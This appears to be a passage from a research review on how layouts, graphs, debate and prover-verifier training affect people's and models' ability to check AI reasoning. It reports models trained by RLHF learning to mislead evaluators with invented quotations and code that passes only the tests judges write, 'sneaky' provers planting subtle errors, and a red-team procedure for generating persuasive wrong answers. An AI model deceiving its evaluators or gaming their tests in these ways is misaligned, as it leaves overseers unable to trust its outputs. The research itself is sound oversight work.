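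Other systems highlight the result of a check. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) presents a chatbot that links statements about a dataset to the underlying records, marking supporting data in blue and inconsistencies in red. In the first experiment, correct statements tended to seem more accurate to readers who had these links than to readers who had no explanation. In the second experiment, four of the ten statements were wrong, and their inconsistencies were marked in red. Unlike the highlights in *HoT*, the red marks show errors that a program has already found, so the judge mainly has to decide whether to believe the program. The marks don't help her with errors that the program misses.

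Marking claims in place keeps the qualifiers and the order of events visible to the judge. In the Dolexin answer, she would still see "at every age" beside the claim about paracetamol. But highlighting can't reveal a missing warning, so she also needs the original question and an instruction to check whether the answer leaves out anything important.

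## Laying out reasoning as prose, plans, programs or graphs

A list of claims shows a judge what to check, but not which claims depend on which others. Ma (2026) argues in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* that ordinary prose has the same weakness. Ma is writing about scientific papers, but AI systems also explain their answers in prose, and researchers have begun to test plans, programs and graphs as alternatives. Developers can also train a model to write solutions that are easier to check, but a new layout can be applied to reasoning that already exists.

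### The argument against prose

An author who has thought an argument through knows which claims rest on which evidence and assumptions. Ma pictures this knowledge as a graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by arrows (edges). To write prose, the author has to put the points in a single sequence. She leaves out assumptions that would be tedious to list and replaces arrows with words like "therefore". She may admit a limitation in one paragraph without saying which claims it weakens. Every reader who wants to check the argument must then reconstruct the graph, work they could skip if the author had recorded it.

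Ma proposes publishing such a graph, called a blueprint, alongside each paper. Its nodes hold claims, evidence and assumptions, and its arrows show what supports or contradicts what. A reviewer could pick one claim and inspect only its supporting material. A program can also flag obvious gaps, such as a claim the author has marked as supported although no arrow leads to it. The idea comes from a tool that mathematicians use to divide long proofs into short statements, each of which the program Lean can check. Outside mathematics, no program can settle whether the evidence supports a claim, so the judge still has to decide.

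Graphs can mislead too. Part of Ma's own case needs three premises together to prove its conclusion, but linking each to the conclusion with a separate arrow would suggest that any one was enough. Ma also accepts that an author could hide the hardest part of an argument inside one large node, and that an adversary could generate a plausible graph as easily as plausible prose. Ma has not yet fully tested the hypothesis that graphs reduce the effort of checking.

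### One solution in four layouts

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea on school arithmetic in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*. One problem was to find the area, in square feet, of a bathroom floor 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long. The answer is 50. The illustrative solution below contains a mistake.

> 1. The width is 10 × 6 = 60 inches.
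> 2. The length is 20 × 6 = 120 inches.
> 3. The width in feet is 60 ÷ 12 = 5.
> 4. The length in feet is 120 ÷ 10 = 12.
> 5. The area is 5 × 12 = 60 square feet.

The researchers wanted each solution to have the same content in every layout. They had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet tag the facts, steps, formulas, calculations and variables, with a special tag for the wrong step. A language model then combined the tagged solution with a fixed template for each layout. An ordinary program would have been safer for this last stage, since it can't reword anything by accident.

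The plain layout presents the steps as text. This is how models usually display a chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that leads to an answer. A second layout, interactive steps, keeps the text but shows one step at a time. A third turns the steps into pseudo-code, a simplified program:

```
width_in  = 10 * 6            # 60
length_in = 20 * 6            # 120
width_ft  = width_in / 12     # 5
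length_ft = length_in / 10    # 12
area      = width_ft * length_ft   # 60
```

The fourth draws the quantities as boxes and the operations as arrows, roughly like this:

```
10 tiles × 6 in → 60 in  → ÷ 12 → 5 ft  ─┐

× → 60 sq ft
20 tiles × 6 in → 120 in → ÷ 10 → 12 ft ─┘
```

In the graph, the two conversions are in matching places on parallel branches, which makes the stray 10 easier to notice. A judge who doubts the length can also follow the lower branch and ignore the width. With only five steps, this is almost as easy to see in prose. The solutions in the experiment had four to seven steps, so they test the argument about dependencies only weakly.

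Each of the 125 undergraduates used one layout. They judged ten solutions and named the faulty step in any they rejected.

| Layout | Correct judgments | Faulty step found | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive steps | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

### How much of the gain comes from the graph

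Unlike the plain layout, the three interactive layouts put the problem beside the solution, summarised the key quantities, gave each variable its own colour and added buttons for moving through the steps. One of them, the interactive steps, kept the reasoning as text and still achieved more than half of the graph's advantage over plain steps (7.1 of the 12.1 points in accuracy and 13.2 of the 19.1 points in finding the faulty step). The differences among the interactive layouts were not statistically significant. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence for the shared features than for drawing the dependencies as a graph.

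The study can't show which feature helped either. Zhou and colleagues borrowed the colours from *HoT*, in which highlights tended to make people believe wrong answers. The colours may have helped here, or they may have done harm that the summaries and buttons offset.

Each student saw one correct solution and nine wrong ones, one for each type of error. A student who rejected all ten would have scored 90%, more than any group averaged, so greater suspicion alone could have raised accuracy. But some of the gain must come from better detection. Whatever share of correct solutions each group accepted, its score implies that the graph group rejected at least 84% of the wrong ones and the plain group at most 82%.

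The scores for finding the faulty step are better evidence, because a judge can't locate an error just by being suspicious, and picking a step at random would find it only 14% to 25% of the time.

Zhou and colleagues' study gives only a rough estimate of how often students rejected correct solutions, because each student judged just one, for a total of about 31 per layout. If students accepted 80% of these, the margin of error would be about plus or minus 14 percentage points. The researchers included only one correct solution because a balanced test of all nine error types would have needed 18 solutions per person, and they feared that students would tire. But they could have shown each student five of the nine error types and five correct solutions.

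The statistics also contain errors. The paper reports the same result, H(3) = 13.12 with p = 0.004, for overall accuracy, finding the faulty step and time. Three different outcomes are very unlikely to produce identical figures, so at least two of these are probably copying errors. The figure for time is the most doubtful, since the follow-up tests found no significant difference in time between any two layouts. The follow-up tests for the other two outcomes have separate figures and favour the graph over plain steps quite strongly (p = 0.003 for accuracy and p < 0.001 for the faulty step). But one test of the interactive steps has a value of 300.8 for a statistic that can only be a whole or half number. The exact p-values deserve little weight until someone reanalyses the data.

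These students could have solved every problem themselves, so they are more like a capable judge with too much to read than a judge who can't follow the reasoning. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, where people had no means of checking a solution, seeing the model's reasoning just made them accept more answers.

### Plans, subquestions and templates

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion, because in their experiment the plain chain of thought did best. They compared six formats, all written by OpenAI's GPT-5. Besides the plain chain and a direct answer, there were four more elaborate ones, which the bathroom floor can illustrate:

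- Plan-and-Solve first states a plan, such as "find both sides in feet, then multiply", and then carries it out.
- Least-to-Most divides the problem into subquestions, such as "How wide is the floor in feet?", and answers them in order.
- Buffer of Thoughts starts from a general template for problems of the same kind and then fills it in.
- Self-consistency samples several chains and shows how many agree on the answer.

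The 50 participants came from university classes. Each worked on arithmetic, logic puzzles or factual questions that combine several pieces of information. For the error-finding task, each participant read one problem in all six formats, and the researchers had planted an error in some of them. The last column is the number of participants who chose that format as the most helpful overall. Five others saw no difference.

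| Format | Errors noticed | Right step named | False alarms | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chain | 91.7% (22 of 24) | 95.5% (21 of 22) | 7.7% (2 of 26) | 11 |
| Plan-and-Solve | 95.8% (23 of 24) | 57.1% (12 of 21) | 19.2% (5 of 26) | 13 |
| Least-to-Most | 92.3% (24 of 26) | 90.5% (19 of 21) | 20.8% (5 of 24) | 11 |
| Buffer of Thoughts | 96.3% (26 of 27) | 52.2% (12 of 23) | 17.4% (4 of 23) | 7 |
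| Self-consistency | 93.5% (43 of 46) | 73.2% (30 of 41) | 12.5% (13 of 104) | 0 |
| Direct answer | 96.2% (25 of 26) | 60.0% (15 of 25) | 12.5% (3 of 24) | 3 |

People noticed nearly all the errors in every format. The detection rate was lowest for the plain chain, but only by a judgment or two. Lim and colleagues write that the plain chain better supports both detecting and locating errors, but in their figures it has an advantage only in locating them.

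The advantage over Plan-and-Solve is large. People identified the wrong step correctly in 21 of 22 judgments with the plain chain and 12 of 21 with Plan-and-Solve, a gap that would arise by chance only about four times in 1,000 if the judgments were independent. The advantage over Least-to-Most is a single judgment, since people picked the wrong location once with the plain chain and twice with Least-to-Most. These figures leave out people who missed the error or said they couldn't determine where it was. Counting them as failures lowers the shares to 88% for the plain chain, 73% for Least-to-Most and 50% for Plan-and-Solve.

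The difference in false alarms is much weaker evidence. The plain chain had two false alarms out of 26 and Plan-and-Solve had five out of 26, a gap that would arise by chance about 40% of the time.

The researchers also used few faulty solutions, planting errors in only six plain chains and six Plan-and-Solve solutions, so a few awkward cases could have produced much of the gap. Plan-and-Solve may create such cases because a solution can describe an operation in its plan and carry it out later. If the error is in the plan, a judge might reasonably name the later step instead and be marked wrong.

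The researchers also planted errors unevenly. For arithmetic and logic they altered all six formats, but for factual questions they altered only Least-to-Most and Buffer of Thoughts, where they could change a fact cleanly. The plain chains on factual questions were therefore always right. This means the detection and false-alarm figures for Least-to-Most cover a different mix of subjects from those for the plain chain. Plan-and-Solve had the same coverage as the plain chain, so comparing those two is fairer.

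A judge who reads six versions of the same problem can find errors more easily by comparing a faulty version with sound ones. This may be why people noticed so many errors. In ordinary use, a judge would have only one version.

Lim and colleagues do not say whether the planted errors changed the final answers. They started from problems that GPT-5 had answered correctly in all six formats, then edited a step. In every format, at least 90% of the people who named a step said the error affected the answer, but that is their opinion, and many had named the wrong step. If some answers stayed correct, the rates at which people noticed errors do not measure how often they would detect wrong answers.

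### Why the two experiments differ

Plain steps did worst in the first experiment and best in the second, but the two experiments compared them with different formats. Zhou and colleagues rearranged the same reasoning and added tools for reading it. Lim and colleagues had GPT-5 write new reasoning for each format, so the length and wording also differed, and most of the elaborate formats were longer.

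A plan also groups the steps without showing which earlier results each one uses. Lim and colleagues asked people which step led most directly to the answer and measured their agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The plain chain scored 0.30, Plan-and-Solve 0.26, Least-to-Most 0.19 and Buffer of Thoughts 0.11. Headings and templates apparently did not make that step more obvious. These results are weak evidence against graphs, because none of the six formats used them.

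Students found the faulty step in 66% of plain solutions in the first experiment and 88% in the second, even when failures to name a step are counted as misses. This gap between the plain formats is larger than any between layouts in the first experiment, so the choice of problems, errors and procedure may matter more than the layout. Comparing percentages across the two experiments therefore makes little sense.

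Both results fit the view that tools for reading the steps help, while extra plans and headings may not. Visible dependencies may help too, but they need a separate test. Researchers could give every group the same summary, colours and buttons, and vary only whether each step lists the earlier steps it uses. For the bathroom floor, step 5 would be labelled "from steps 3 and 4". These labels show the same dependencies as the graph and add only a few words, so they would be reasonable to try first.

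### Graphs for arguments in words

*Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested graphs on verbal and visual reasoning with 204 people. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mapped the premises, intermediate conclusions, support and objections for each answer, and the system produced both a text and a graph from that map. For verbal questions, the graph improved trust calibration, which is how well people's trust in an answer matches whether it is right. The benefit was larger on harder questions and among people who scored higher on analytical thinking. For visual questions, the graph made calibration worse.

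This is better evidence for the argument about prose than the arithmetic experiment, because the text and graph came from the same map. It still doesn't isolate the effect of showing dependencies, since the graph also shortened each statement to a few words and hid the full text until the reader pointed at it. The opposite result for visual questions means a designer can't assume a graph will help with a new kind of task.

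Graphs are also limited in how much they can show. Ten people who helped Wang and colleagues with the design complained that boxes full of sentences were like reading the text again, and that large graphs made them keep dragging the view around. One suggested three or four layers of three to five boxes each, or 20 boxes at most. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) examined reasoning with 28 to 154 checkable sentences per problem. A graph that small would have to merge or hide most of those steps, and one of the merged or hidden steps may contain the error.

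The tool in *When the Chain Breaks* lists the steps of long reasoning one by one or groups them into sections, and marks suspected errors in red. Its designers chose to flag too many steps rather than too few. They reasoned that a false flag adds only one check, while a missed error sends the reader back to search the whole text. That is true only if the reader does search, instead of trusting the unmarked steps.

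A graph can also carry information that a single chain of reasoning doesn't contain. In *Reasoning Consensus* (Parulekar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), four models each solve a problem three times, and a program merges matching steps from the 12 resulting chains into one graph. A basic fact's weight is the share of chains it appears in. For a later step, the program multiplies that share by the average weight of the step's best-supported set of premises. A step that appears in 8 of the 12 chains, with premises averaging 0.5, gets a weight of 8/12 × 0.5, or about 0.33.

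In one tax case, the chains split six to six. The graph showed that both sides started from the same facts, but the wrong side relied on a miscalculation that only two chains contained. The weights don't always identify the right side, because models can share a mistake. Across seven question sets, choosing the answer with the greatest weight was right 69.4% of the time, compared with 69.0% for a simple majority vote.

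The graph saved readers time. Parulekar and colleagues asked 18 people to find the main step behind the majority answer and the step where two answers diverged. They succeeded 82% of the time with either the graph or a tally of votes, and 79% with the transcript of a debate between models. The median time was 3.4 minutes with the graph, 4.4 with the transcript and 5.1 with the tally. Participants didn't have to judge which answer was right, so the study shows only that people find the point of disagreement sooner with the graph.

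*Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that shows a model's reasoning as an outline of topics that people can edit. Sixteen participants used it to interrupt mistakes and steer the model towards answers that suited them. This is useful for decisions that depend on personal priorities, but a judge who has helped write the reasoning may be less willing to reject the result.

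### Preference and performance

Wang and colleagues found that, in both kinds of task, people preferred the format that left them worse calibrated. For verbal questions, people rated the graph as more demanding and less satisfying than text, although it improved their calibration. For visual questions, they rated it as more engaging and helpful, although it made their calibration worse. The extra effort might partly explain the benefit on verbal questions, as it did for people who had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

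Lim and colleagues report a similar mismatch, but theirs is less clear. Plan-and-Solve was the most popular format, but it beat the plain chain by only 13 votes to 11. Least-to-Most got the most votes (13 of 50) for making it easy to see where the reasoning went wrong. It also had the highest false-alarm rate, which the researchers treat as a contradiction. But people named the right step in 19 of 21 cases with that format, so the votes for it had some basis.

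In the arithmetic experiment, students rated the interactive layouts higher than plain steps and also performed better with them. Ratings matched performance less closely among the three interactive layouts. The graph was rated highest for satisfaction and the pseudo-code for engagement, while willingness to study with the layout was highest for the interactive steps, which had the lowest accuracy of the three. Each student used and rated only one layout, so no student compared them directly.

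As in the nutrition experiment, ratings are a poor guide to accuracy, but they can still help predict whether people will use a format. If judges dislike a graph that helps them, it may be worth testing whether text with the dependencies marked helps as much.

### Putting the conclusion first

A layout also fixes the order of the parts. A plain chain of thought puts the reasoning before the conclusion, whereas lawyers and military officers often state the conclusion first and then defend it. In *From "Thinking" to "Justifying"*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied this convention in a prompt that asks the model for four headed parts: its answer, two or three key facts, an explanation of how they support the answer, and a restatement of the conclusion.

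Four mid-sized open models answered yes-or-no questions about law, medicine and finance. On average they were right 83.9% of the time with this format, 78.6% with ordinary chain of thought and 80.9% when they answered directly. No person judged the outputs, so the experiment can't show whether the format helps people tell right answers from wrong ones.

Even the gain in the models' accuracy needs some caution. When Qian and colleagues removed the instructions about stating and separating the conclusion, average accuracy fell to 51.0%. On one financial task it fell to 35.1%, whereas the same models had scored 94.3% by simply answering. Accuracy may have dropped partly because the scoring program could no longer find the answer in the text.

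The researchers again used a program to score the quality of the justifications. It looked for features such as a "Conclusion" heading, specific numbers and phrases like "according to". All six scores correlated positively with correctness, at between 0.20 and 0.42. But the program gives an invented fact the same credit as a real one, and a model trained to maximize these scores could get high ones with any answer. Qian and colleagues believe that the structure makes errors easier for reviewers to find, but warn that it may also make wrong answers more convincing. They leave testing with human judges to future work.

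Stating the conclusion first tells a judge at once what she has to check, which matters if she has only a few seconds. The drawback is that she then reads the facts already knowing which answer they are meant to support. An interface could show her the facts first even if the model wrote its answer first. A researcher could compare the two reading orders by showing judges the same four parts both ways, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

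## Testing a format against answers trained to convince

Many of the wrong answers in the experiments so far were a model's ordinary mistakes or errors that researchers had planted. A model rewarded whenever a judge accepts its answer will make different mistakes, because training reinforces the ones that judges miss.

An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that 80% of a model's wrong answers contain a contradiction that a certain format makes visible, and that judges reject exactly those, for a detection rate of 80%. A developer then has the model write 16 drafts of each wrong answer and keeps the one most likely to pass. If the drafts are independent and the selection is perfect, the chosen draft contains a contradiction only when all 16 do, which happens 0.8¹⁶, or about 3%, of the time. Detection falls from 80% to about 3%, although the judges and the format haven't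 changed. Real selection is less efficient, but it also lowers detection. A format can withstand this selection only if a wrong answer can't be written without showing its flaw, as with the drawn path that has to cross a wall.

### More approval, fewer errors caught

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to score well with a reward model that predicts people's ratings. They had people judge a model's answers from before and after this training.

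One task used two-option questions from QuALITY. The model chose an option and argued for it, and 35 evaluators had three minutes with the argument and the full passage. The researchers tried two reward models. One predicted how people had judged arguments in Khan and colleagues' experiments, and the other predicted the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two models.

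In the other task, the model wrote short Python programs. Ten students had ten minutes to check each program and could run it on their own test cases. Students in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers imitated them by rewarding programs for passing the two easiest tests in the benchmark.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers rejected |
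|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 59.0% → 34.9% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 53.3% → 29.8% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 70.4% → 52.1% |

The model's true accuracy barely changed in any of the three settings. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the drop cannot be due to a change in which questions it got wrong.

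Greater leniency doesn't explain it either, since more lenient judges would also have accepted more right answers. If true accuracy stayed the same (about half in the reading task), then by the earlier formula for S, acceptance of right answers fell by about ten points in the first setting and barely changed in the other two. The evaluators also didn't put in less effort. They used the full three minutes in the reading task both before and after training, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540).

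### How the wrong answers changed

The format stayed the same throughout, so the difference came from how the model used it. Before training, the model often made its wrong arguments easy to recognize, for example by arguing for one option at the start and the other at the end. After training, it argued for one option throughout. Contradictions in ChatGPT's explanations had helped judges in the experiments by Kim and colleagues and by Si and colleagues, but such clues disappear when a model is rewarded for getting its answers accepted.

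The model invented quotations both before and after training, but evaluators found the later ones more convincing. A program that matched quotations against the source text would have caught the invented ones, but not the genuine lines that the trained model picked to argue that the Belphins, characters in one story, were an alien race. The Belphins were robots, but the evaluator wrote that the argument "provides the evidence needed".

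In programming, the trained model's wrong programs often passed every test the evaluators thought of. In one case, the trained model's program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's, while the original model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the evaluator's first one. The trained model's wrong programs also had more tangled logic and fewer helper functions (small named parts that a reader can check separately), so evaluators had to rely on their tests.

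The researchers also trained models with a perfect reward, which depended only on whether the answer was right. Accuracy rose, and the rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose much less than with the imperfect rewards. But in the reading task many evaluators chose "unsure", because the training hadn't rewarded good explanations.

### A dispute about the training

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that faults in the training setup may account for much of this result. The code cut each story to about 480 tokens, and GPT-4o estimated that this left the language model without the information needed to answer the question in about 87% of examples. The reward model received none of the story, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right.

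Chandna and colleagues reran the setting with general preferences, using a newer model that read the whole story and reasoned before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but cut the story as in the original experiment, accuracy stayed near chance. They did not rerun the programming task, but they found that its code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code.

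*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a longer version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and his co-authors. They say such cuts are common in popular training software, and that they withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long text.

The critique weakens the claim that ordinary training produces such misleading answers. Chandna and colleagues accept that rewarding human approval gives models an incentive to mislead, but expect the effect to be smaller with a sound setup. They did not repeat the human study, whose main finding was that people with the source in front of them detected far fewer wrong answers after training had selected those answers for sounding right.

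### The prover-verifier game

Developers can also train models to write answers that are easier to check. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a game in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker, trusted verifier to accept an answer, whether or not it is right. The verifier benefits only from messages it can check for itself.

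In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI built a version of the prover-verifier game for language models and tested it on grade-school mathematics. They wanted the verifier to accept the helpful prover's correct solutions and reject every wrong solution that a similar prover could write. The second condition is stricter than a high detection rate, because a verifier that catches 95% of a sample of wrong solutions still fails it if a model can find and repeat a trick used in the other 5%.

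Each round of training has three steps.

1. The researchers train a verifier to tell right solutions from wrong ones. It has about a thousandth of the prover's computing power behind it, and it learns from equal numbers of right and wrong solutions by the original prover and those of earlier rounds.
2. They train the prover, a single model that they instruct to be either helpful or sneaky. In the helpful role it earns a reward for right solutions that the verifier rates highly, and in the sneaky role for wrong solutions that the verifier rates highly.
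3. They add the new solutions to the verifier's examples, including the wrong ones that fooled it, and begin the next round with fresh copies of both models.

The reward depends on how a solution's score compares with the average score of other solutions to the same problem. A sneaky solution that scores 0.8 above that average gets a reward of 0.8 if it is wrong and -0.8 if it is right. Any solution below the average gets -1. A trick that works in one round becomes training data for the next verifier, so the sneaky prover has to find a new one. This took more and more training as the rounds went on.

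### What people could check in 45 seconds

To find out whether solutions written for a small model also suit people, the researchers gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution, without paper or a calculator. They excluded four who did no better than chance and collected 15,983 judgments. The solutions came from the original model, from the helpful prover after each round, and from a model trained only to get the right answer. Half of the solutions were correct.

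OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that the model trained only for correctness became more accurate, but contractors took longer to judge its solutions and made nearly twice as many errors. Contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions over the rounds. By the end, they judged these solutions about as well as the original model's, although the prover solved many more problems.

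The wrong solutions in this test were the helpful prover's own mistakes, so the result is weak evidence about persuasive errors. People saw the sneaky prover's solutions only in an earlier pilot, where ten contractors had one minute per solution. They caught a fairly high share of the wrong ones, but that share fell from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues warn that practice or tiredness may have affected the results, because the contractors saw the rounds in order over a month. Practice should have made them better, so tiredness or subtler errors are likelier reasons for the decline.

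The main test also reports overall accuracy rather than D and S, so it can't show whether contractors caught more errors or accepted more correct solutions.

OpenAI's examples show how the text changed. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The original model went straight to the two multiplications. After one round, the helpful prover restated every fact at length, using phrases such as "From the problem description, we know that". After five rounds, it gave each fact once, followed by the one calculation that used it. By contrast, the model trained only for correctness solved each problem in several different ways, and its text eventually became almost unintelligible.

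The errors in the sneaky solutions also changed. In the first round, the prover wrote that 5 × 9 = 36, an error that anyone who checks the arithmetic will see. By the third, it gave Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15. The multiplication is correct and the 5 appears in the problem, but it belongs to her father. To notice the error, a judge has to compare each number with the problem, as with the basketball summaries in which a reference pointed to the wrong cell.

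The study cannot separate the effects of format and content. The researchers imposed no layout and rewarded the text as a whole, so wording, order, length and reasoning all changed together. The models also solved different problems and made different mistakes. A fairer test of the format would present the same solutions in both the original style and the trained one.

### The legibility tax and the translator

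The helpful prover was less accurate than the model trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax. According to OpenAI, the game improved accuracy half as much as training for correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put accuracy at 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained only for correctness.

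Part of the tax may arise because the prover's solution had to serve as both its working and its explanation. Kirchner and colleagues suggested having one model solve the problem freely and a second make the working readable. Kim and Lee tried this in February 2026. They first trained a solver for correctness and then left it unchanged. A faithful translator rewrites the solver's solution without changing the answer, while a sneaky translator, which is given the right answer, writes a convincing case for a different one. As in the original game, a small verifier learns to tell right answers from wrong ones.

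| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 school mathematics problems |
|---|---|
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Faithful translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary game, as reproduced by Kim and Lee | 22.3% |

The translator lost almost no accuracy, but that was nearly guaranteed because its instructions include the solver's final answer. The 22.3% is also a poor estimate of the tax, because Kim and Lee used much smaller models than OpenAI did, changed several details and stopped after four rounds. They note that their ordinary prover could not reason before writing its proof, which may also have lowered its accuracy.

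Kim and Lee did no tests with people, so it is unknown whether the translations are easier to check. They observe that the text became shorter and more structured, but one of their samples gives reason for doubt. In it, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question asks for the total. After eight rounds, the faithful translator works out that 3 × 42 = 126 and then gives the answer as 168, leaving out the final addition. The sneaky translator writes almost the same two steps and answers 126. Only the wrong answer follows from the last line shown, so a hurried judge could easily choose it. The translator also has to keep the solver's mistakes, and 43% of the solutions it rewrites here are wrong.

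Neither this study nor the rerun by Chandna and colleagues adds human judgments, so they don't show whether training for checkability helps people outside school mathematics. In Rahman and colleagues' COVID-19 experiment, consultants that argued for wrong answers misled people on another subject, but those models had not been trained on what judges accept.

### A procedure for any format

A team without the means to train a model can still run a useful test by generating many persuasive answers and selecting among them.

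1. Choose questions with known answers, and collect ordinary wrong answers to them in the format under test.
2. Have a strong model write at least 16 versions of a wrong answer to each question, using everything the format allows. Keep the format's own checks switched on, so that a program still removes any quote it cannot match. Then have a second model pick the version that a judge is most likely to accept.
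3. Select the right answers in the same way. Otherwise judges may learn to recognise the style of the wrong ones. This happened in the early rounds of Kirchner and colleagues' game, when a very small model could tell helpful solutions from sneaky ones by their surface features.
4. Show new judges equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and give another group the bare answers.
5. Study the wrong answers that passed, tell the attacking model what worked, and repeat the test with fresh questions and judges.

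Using more than one kind of attack is worthwhile. Wen and colleagues tried a method for detecting deception from a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on their own model.

About 65 judgments of wrong answers per condition are enough to confirm a drop in detection as large as the one in their first reading setting. That number does not yet allow for correlation between judgments by the same judge.

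The invented results below show what to look for. When answers contain ordinary mistakes, the format has an S of 0.90 and a D of 0.75.

| Result with persuasive answers | S | D |
|---|---|---|
| The format holds up | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Persuasive errors get through | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Judges become suspicious of everything | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Judges cannot tell right from wrong | 0.60 | 0.40 |

In the last row, S and D add up to 1, so judges accept right and wrong answers at the same rate, 60%. The format also fails if it lowers D without raising S, compared with the group that saw bare answers, because judges would then do better without the support.

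The failure in the second row is the easiest to miss. If 90% of answers are right, judges' overall accuracy falls only from 88.5% to 85% when the share of wrong answers they accept rises from 25% to 60%.

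## Replacing the human judge with a language model

After finding a format that works for people, a team may want a language model to do the everyday checking because it is quick and costs little per answer. Researchers also use models as stand-ins for people to test formats before paying for a human study. The team is assuming that formats that help people also help models, and the researchers are assuming the reverse.

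### The same answers for both kinds of judge

To test these assumptions, a researcher has to give people and models the same questions, the same right and wrong answers, and the same formats. If adding quotations raises people's detection rate from 60% to 70% but leaves a model's at 60%, the result of interest is the 10-point difference in improvement. Separate studies of people and models can't measure that difference reliably, because one may have used errors that were easier to detect.

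The gap depends on four measured rates, so detecting it takes more data than comparing two. It requires about 730 judgments of wrong answers per format from each kind of judge, roughly twice the earlier figure of 350. Extra model judgments are cheap, but repeated runs on the same 50 wrong answers provide little information about other wrong answers.

Unlike a person, a model that keeps no memory between requests can judge the same answer in every format. But if the questions come from a public set such as QuALITY, they may have been in the model's training data, so new questions are safer. Each kind of judge also needs its own unaided baseline.

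Some formats change when a model reads them. If the model accepts only text, a graph becomes a list of boxes and arrows, and colours disappear. A link is no use to a model that can't open it. Researchers should therefore report exactly what each judge received.

If the model is used only as a substitute for people in choosing formats, its accuracy matters less than whether it ranks the formats as people do. A random ranking would match people's ranking half the time with two formats, but only one time in 24 with four.

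### Debate with weaker models as judges

Kenton and colleagues ran a large early test of model judges in 2024, using 128 two-option questions from each of nine sets. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro argued the cases. The judges were the same model and three weaker ones, with no humans. All four models are now several generations old.

In three of the sets, only the advocates could read the article that went with each question, and a program checked their quotations. In the other six, the judge saw everything the advocates saw, so it could be at a disadvantage only in skill. One of these six used images, and only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge it. The table compares debate with the judge answering alone, without the article, on the eight text-only sets.

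| Judge | Judge lacks the article | Judge lacks only skill |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (the weakest) | Debate no better | Debate worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Debate better | Debate better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Debate better | No clear difference (p = 0.10) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same model as the advocates) | Debate better | Debate worse |

Debate generally beat consultancy, in which the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. But all four judges did better when they could read the article themselves than with any debate. A model can usually read a long article that a person with 90 seconds can't, so a team with a model judge should first try giving it the source.

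Kenton and colleagues also tested a consultant that argued for the answer it would give, as an AI system normally does. The consultant, Gemini 1.5 Pro, chose correctly on 88% of the questions with an article and 84% of the other text questions. Its arguments convinced judges about equally whether its choice was right or wrong. When an opponent argued the other side, judges accepted slightly fewer right choices and rejected many more wrong ones, much as people did in the COVID-19 debates.

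Consultants misled judges more often with wrong answers they had chosen themselves than with ones they were assigned. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the questions a strong model gets wrong are also hard for its judge. If so, experiments that assign wrong answers at random overstate how many of a system's own mistakes judges would catch.

Khan and colleagues found that debates over a hidden story helped both human and model judges. Without a hidden text, the two may differ. Carro and colleagues' debates on unfamiliar subjects raised people's accuracy, but the title of their 2026 paper reports that weaker AI models did not correct their judgments.

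### When the evidence leaves something out

An AI agent carries out tasks with tools such as a search engine. The agent and a model that checks its work often receive only the text that a tool prints. Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, tested what happens when this text is misleading, using the tools of a research assistant for a historical archive. One search matched 4,772 documents from 1920 but returned only 20, and its output began "Found 20 document(s)".

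Jeffries wrote a false answer for each of 40 tool results, such as that the archive held exactly 20 documents from 1920. Three models judged whether the tool's output supported each answer, once with misleading wording and once with wording that supplied what was missing.

| What the misleading wording left out | Accepted with misleading wording | Accepted with clear wording |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the document had not been searched | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
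| There were more results than the tool listed | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
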